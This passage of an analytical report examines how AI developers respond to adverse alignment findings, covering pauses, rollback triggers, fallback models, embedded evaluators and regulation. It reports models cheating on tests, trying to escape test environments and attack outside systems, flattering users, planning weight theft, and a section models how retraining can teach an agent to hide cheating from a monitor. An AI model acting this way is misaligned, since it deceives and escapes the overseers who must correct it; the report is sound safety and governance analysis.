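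*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states the main worry about these results in its title. Anthropic has some experimental evidence for it. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model then tried to escape its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. Heavy cheating in training can therefore cause more dangerous behaviour, but the experiment does not show that every model with a high score on Gray Swan's test would behave the same way.

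Gray Swan can publish these rates but cannot order anyone to act on them. The tracker was less than a week old in early December, so it is too soon to judge the developers' response. Customers can respond straight away, depending on how they use the model. A business that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to summarise documents may face little risk, but one that lets it delete files should consider another model or have someone approve the deletions.

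### What stopped, and for how long

| Model or activity | Stage | Sales at stake | What stopped | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use | None directly | Staff access | Not published |
| OpenAI's research model | Internal research | None directly | All use and training | Indefinite |
| Training of OpenAI's next models | Before release | Future sales | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
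| Astra | Before release | Future sales | Parts of development, and the release | 27 days from first finding to release |
| Anthropic's riskier training tasks | Before release | Future sales | Training on them | Several weeks; longer for some |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On sale | Current sales | Nothing for customers | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | With customers or partners | Current sales | Hacking tests | None announced for customers or partners |

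Developers stopped work only on models they had not yet released to customers. One explanation is that a pause costs far more once people are paying for a model. Another is that the internal versions were more dangerous because they ran without the safeguards used in the customer versions. Both are probably true, but these cases don't show how much each mattered, because the models with the most revenue at stake usually also had the most safeguards.

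The Astra delay is some evidence against a purely financial explanation, because OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales of its best model while its competitors were selling theirs. But customers had not yet built anything on Astra, so the delay did not break their products or send them to a competitor in the middle of a project. OpenAI had withdrawn a model from customers before, when it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it had a good earlier version to replace it.

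Mythos 5 is the most informative case because partners used it without the safeguards that developers cite when they defend keeping a model on sale, and two sets of tests had found that it would act against real systems. Anthropic responded by writing better rules for its use. The partners' work may well have justified that response, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of the benefits and the danger for these users.

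## What the record predicts for flagged AI models

The older cases and the incidents of 2026 suggest a two-part prediction about what a developer will do after an adverse finding about the alignment of one of its models:

1. If few people depend on the flagged model and a substitute is ready, the developer will suspend it within about two weeks.
2. If the flagged model is a leading product, the developer will keep it available to most customers for at least 90 days and rely on interim measures, unless an outside authority intervenes or people outside the company see harm first.

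The time limits are somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could test the prediction without them. A rollback counts as a withdrawal. Visible harm makes withdrawal more likely but does not guarantee it, since GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

A developer can depend on a model that earns it no revenue. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company would find it hard to switch off an internal model that supplied much of that help. The long-running model that OpenAI paused was easier to give up because only some staff had access to it.

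The 2026 incidents fit the prediction, but they are not an independent test because they helped suggest it. They also leave one combination unexamined.

| | Safeguards in place | Safeguards missing or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Many people depend on the model | GPT-5.6 Sol: kept | Mythos 5, among Anthropic's partners: kept |
| Few people depend on it | No clear case | OpenAI's research model: stopped; its long-running model: paused |

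A developer can be expected to suspend a little-used model with working safeguards if dependence matters more than safeguards, and to keep it if safeguards matter more. Mythos 5 suggests that dependence matters more, but it is only one case.

### Why a developer might keep a flagged model

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. It might not, partly because a single attempt usually has more than one possible explanation. Stopping is then harder to argue for than continuing, because staff who want to stop must persuade their colleagues that the model is dangerous, and their opponents need only show that it might not be.

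*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies have already seen AIs planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident. It claims the reasons were that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that it had misbehaved only because the test was contrived. The page adds that it is hard to get companies to shut down a source of revenue.

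Both explanations can be correct, and a developer can check them. If the test was contrived, the behaviour should disappear in a more realistic test. If the model was merely incompetent, that explanation is no longer reassuring once a more capable model arrives. A developer that relies on either explanation should therefore write down what result would change its mind.

The page's claim that companies did not respond to warnings by taking models offline is out of date, because OpenAI has since taken its long-running model offline in response to warnings. The point about revenue has held up better, since no developer in the 2026 incidents announced that it had withdrawn a model from paying customers.

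Barkett and colleagues make a broader argument about organisations. They identify four mechanisms behind past disasters:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* arises when the ordinary division of labour keeps a warning from the people who could act on it.
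- *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs as regulators grow closer to the companies they oversee.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face all four mechanisms at once. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of structural secrecy, since one team had seen the agents' message board six weeks before the leaders who needed to know about it did. The evidence for the other three mechanisms is less direct, and Barkett and colleagues concede that researchers' resignations and rewritten safety policies would also occur if companies were learning under difficult conditions.

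Rule changes prompted by new safety information suggest that a company is learning, while changes prompted by competition suggest that it is normalizing danger. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts after the break-in, which looks like learning. Anthropic dropped its promise to replace a dangerous deployed model in a rewrite that it justified by pointing to its competitors.

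### Evidence that developers will stop

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

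Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic to delay its latest frontier model, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as willing to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic therefore risked future sales when nobody had ordered it to and no public disaster had occurred, in the same month it first sold shares to the public. This is good evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of revenue.

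Anthropic's pause on releasing its next AI model is much weaker evidence about flagged products. The company was not responding to an adverse finding about a particular model, and Rojas notes that its current models remained available. The pause also may not have cost much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although share prices can rise for many reasons.

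Internal models may soon provide a harder test. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Their opinion is not an adverse finding, but if either company formally adopted it and kept using such a model for research, that would be continued reliance, and the public might not know.

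OpenAI has also argued that limited, monitored use finds faults that tests miss, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one task in 2,000. A test of 500 tasks would have a 22% chance of showing the fault. Over 10,000 monitored tasks, the fault would be almost certain to appear, and a monitor that recognised only half the cases would have a 92% chance of catching at least one.

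This is a good reason to try a new model on a small scale before selling it. It is a weaker reason to keep using a model widely once the fault is known, because wide use is no longer needed to find it. The approach also depends on what the developer does with each discovery. If the developer only trains the monitor to recognise the latest trick, the model is still just as likely to look for another.

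### Why a model is easier to withdraw than an aircraft

An AI developer can usually replace a flagged model with an older version, because it runs the model on computers it controls and can redirect customers' requests. OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and within three days it began replacing it. Customers would lose some quality but still have a service, and the developer would not have to wait months for parts or send engineers to thousands of sites. Airlines did not have this option when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, because they had no earlier version of each aircraft to put back into service.

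In other cases, institutions often justified continued use on the grounds that they had no alternative. The ferry company, for example, had to choose between sailing with a worn lock and not sailing at all. This argument is weaker for a developer that can return to a sound earlier model. It loses much less by stopping, so it should need less evidence before it stops using the new model.

Replacing a flagged model with an earlier one may not help, because the earlier one may also be unsafe. Both Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems during Anthropic's tests, so replacing 4.7 with 4.6 might have achieved little. Developers' control over their models is also incomplete. OpenAI needed nine days to find every copy of its flagged research model, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the model.

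### Why a model can be harder to withdraw

Customers can also switch quickly to a competitor's model, so a developer that acts alone in withdrawing its own may lose them within days. By contrast, when a regulator grounds an aircraft type, the order applies to every airline at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

Those customers might also switch to a worse model. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 5.5 and a tenth of its users moved to Grok, the overall cheating rate would rise to about 5.1%, even if the rest moved to a model that never cheated. Offering an older version of Claude would avoid this problem if that version behaved well enough and most customers accepted it.

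Some customers cannot switch quickly, as the Pentagon found. A developer that also sells to customers who can may lose those customers and leave the others stuck.

Findings about AI are also harder to interpret than many engineering findings. Barkett and colleagues point out that investigators could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion. A model's tendency to deceive leaves no comparable physical trace, and it may vary with the task, the instructions and the surrounding software. Developers can therefore doubt a finding in good faith as well as for convenience.

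Developers may also need the flagged model to help fix itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. If a developer switches the flagged model off, work on a fix may slow down. If the developer keeps it running, a model that might sabotage its work helps to write the tests, read the logs or train its successor. Boeing did not face this conflict, because it did not need a faulty aircraft to help design the repair. A developer can reduce the conflict by giving safety work on a flagged model to a different model and having people check the most important results.

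### When retraining hides the fault

A developer that keeps a flagged model will probably retrain it. Retraining can remove a fault, but it can also teach the model to conceal it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when each outcome is likely.

An AI agent practises tasks, some of which are impossible to do honestly. Success earns a reward of 1, and at first so does cheating, whether or not a monitor catches it. After the developer finds the problem, it withholds the reward from any cheating that the monitor detects. The agent can then cheat openly or take extra trouble to hide it:

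> payoff from open cheating = 1 − chance of detection − cost of cheating
>
> payoff from hidden cheating = 1 − chance of detection − cost of cheating − cost of hiding

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of hidden cheating, and that cheating and hiding each reduce the reward by 0.05. The expected reward is then 0.05 for open cheating, 0.50 for hidden cheating and 0 for giving up on an impossible task, so training favours hidden cheating. Giving up would earn more than hidden cheating only if the monitor caught more than 90% of hidden cheating.

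Before the change, the monitor flagged 90% of the agent's attempts at impossible tasks. Once the agent has learned to hide its cheating, the monitor flags 40%. To the developer, the repair would appear to have removed more than half of the problem, but the agent still cheats on every one of those tasks.

The penalty works much better on tasks that the agent is confident it can do, because honest work can then earn more reward than hidden cheating. Developers can also remove the reward for all cheating, for example by fixing the flaw in the task that allows it, or they can reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI included rewards for such honest reports in its response to the break-in.

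Hochberg's result is theoretical, and he accepts that the Hugging Face incident does not show that training had selected for concealment. But he cites an experiment in which a reasoning model, penalised whenever a monitor caught it cheating, kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. That is enough reason not to treat a lower score on the original test as proof that a model has been fixed. He proposes a second monitor that the developer never uses in training. If the training monitor's detections fall much more than the second monitor's, the model has probably learned to hide its misbehaviour. An outsider should run the second monitor, because the developer could train against it and has a reason to want a good result.

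### The bias of famous disasters

Researchers know most about the organisations that failed badly enough to attract an inquiry. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure.

Studying only the accidents can greatly distort the picture. Suppose organisations receive adverse findings about 100 systems. They remove 80 at once and keep 20, and two of those 20 later cause famous accidents. The organisations kept 20% of the systems, and 10% of those caused an accident. Someone who studies only the accidents will find that the organisation kept the system every time and that disaster always followed.

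CISA's list of exploited software flaws is a better basis than Challenger or the 737 MAX for predicting how often organisations delay, because it includes thousands of ordinary repairs as well as those that ended badly. Federal agencies were late to fix nearly half of the critical flaws that had one-week deadlines, even though a remedy existed for each. Delay therefore seems to be common, and not limited to organisations that later had disasters. But installing an update is different from giving up a leading product, so the CISA figures can't be used to predict how often a developer would give one up.

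Published AI incidents will tend to understate how often developers keep flagged products. Millions of people notice when a developer withdraws a popular model, but people outside the company may never learn that it found a serious fault and kept selling the model. For internal models, the bias could go either way, because a company can continue or abandon a bad training run without outsiders knowing.

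### Triggers set in advance

The simplest proposal is for developers to decide beforehand which results will make them stop. Barkett and colleagues call for enforceable rollback criteria and for staged release, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before each new stage. They also want the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who can approve it. This would keep the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch.

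A rollback trigger has to be a specific number that allows for chance. Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious violation per 1,000 unsupervised tasks, and its reviewers check 20,000 tasks a month. At that rate, they should expect to find about 20 violations a month. If the developer promises to roll the model back when reviewers find 30 or more in a month, a model exactly at the tolerated rate would trigger a false alarm in about 2% of months, while a model with twice that rate would trigger a rollback in about 96%.

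This would create a duty with a deadline, the kind that seems to have helped federal agencies fix software flaws. Its weakness is that a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects more generally to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is asking for restraint while it is ahead of its competitors. A developer could make its promise harder to abandon by writing the trigger into its contracts with customers, who would then have to consent to any change.

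Anthropic has adopted a related fixed rule, under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry.

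A longer wait also gives more time to find faults, but this helps only if someone is looking for them. OpenAI discovered the break-in seven or eight weeks after it first saw the agents' message board. A 60-day wait would have just about covered that period, but a 14-day wait would have ended weeks before the discovery.

### A fallback that works

A ready substitute was among the best-supported conditions for prompt action, so keeping a fallback model ready may be the most useful preparation. The fallback would have to be an older or different model that the developer had tested for the same fault and customers had tried on their own work.

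Keeping a fallback model in use need not be expensive. A company that spends $1 million a month on AI could send 5% of its tasks to the fallback all year. That $50,000 a month would still buy useful work, so the main added burdens would be engineers' time and any loss of quality. The company would find out early which of its tools worked only with the main model. For the most sensitive uses, such as classified military work, it would also need to have the fallback certified in advance.

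A fallback removes a strong excuse for delay, though no one is obliged to use it. It would let a developer act on an ambiguous finding without first proving that the model is dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the same kind of connection that customers use. An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company, with access to staff, documents and internal systems that resembles an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts:

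| Company | Date | Evaluators | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2026 | One METR employee, for three weeks | Found several unknown weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| OpenAI | July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, on site for six days | Investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in | Could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |

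The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive information. Evaluators should be able to take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of the information problem, because they could connect warnings that different teams had seen and make it harder for a developer to keep an adverse finding to itself. It is less certain that they would get a flagged model withdrawn. Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment had similar access and found serious faults, but the arrangement set no limit on how many years of limited assurance would be accepted. Embedded evaluators would have more influence if developers had to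 restrict any model with a serious finding left unresolved for, say, 30 days.

### Power to block a model

Amodei wants governments to have the final say. In June he argued for AI regulation modelled on the FAA, with required technical testing for the most powerful systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as the risks the tests would cover. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. VandeHei and Allen report that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

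The review of Microsoft's GCC High was weak partly because Microsoft chose and paid its own assessors. Anthropic's June proposal addressed that problem. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, the proposal would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and would set up a system to rate and assign them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

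The comparison with the FAA is less reassuring than Amodei probably intends. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but let it fly until after a second crash. Legal power helps most if the developer has to prove that continued use is safe and the regulator has enough staff to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds two weaknesses in another proposal for federal testing: the government evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluator missed a deadline.

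A power to block releases would also not cover many of the relevant cases. If a fault appears two months after release, the regulator needs the power to restrict or recall the model. The European Commission has some of that power, but no US federal agency has an equivalent designed for AI models. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new law in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

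David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. His point about fixed costs holds if the rules apply to everyone. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $10 million.

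But a law could exempt small developers, and Amodei's outline is for frontier AI. An exemption would leave some dangers unaddressed, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Even so, the flagged models that are hardest to withdraw are the leading products of a few large companies, and those companies can afford an audit.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability makes a developer bear more of the loss from an accident, which would have persuaded the ferry company to stop sailing. It works less well when victims cannot trace the harm to a model, or when the loss is more than the developer could pay. It also does little about managers who sincerely underestimate the risk, as some at NASA did. Liability and a power of recall would work better together,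 since a court can compensate people after an accident and a regulator can act before one.

### What would refute the prediction

The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a developer withdrawing its leading model from most customers because of an alignment evaluation, before any outside order or visible harm. One such case would not be enough to reject the prediction. If the prediction means that developers keep 90% of flagged leading products, the chance of at least two withdrawals in the next five cases is about 8%, and the chance of at least three is less than 1%. Three withdrawals in five would therefore be a good reason to abandon the prediction.

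The first part could also be wrong. If developers often kept running flagged models that few people used, despite having good substitutes, habit or weak management would explain their behaviour better than dependence.

"Visible harm" needs a strict definition, or defenders of the prediction could use it to explain away any withdrawal. Harm should count as visible only if someone outside the company publicly reported it before the developer decided to act. The rollback of GPT-4o meets this condition, because users had already posted examples of its flattery.

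Outsiders cannot yet run this test properly, because they do not know how many flagged models developers have quietly kept in use. Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents, the repairs they made and independent checks of the results to an outside body. If that body also recorded whether each model stayed in use, and published the totals each year, it could count the uneventful cases along with the disasters.
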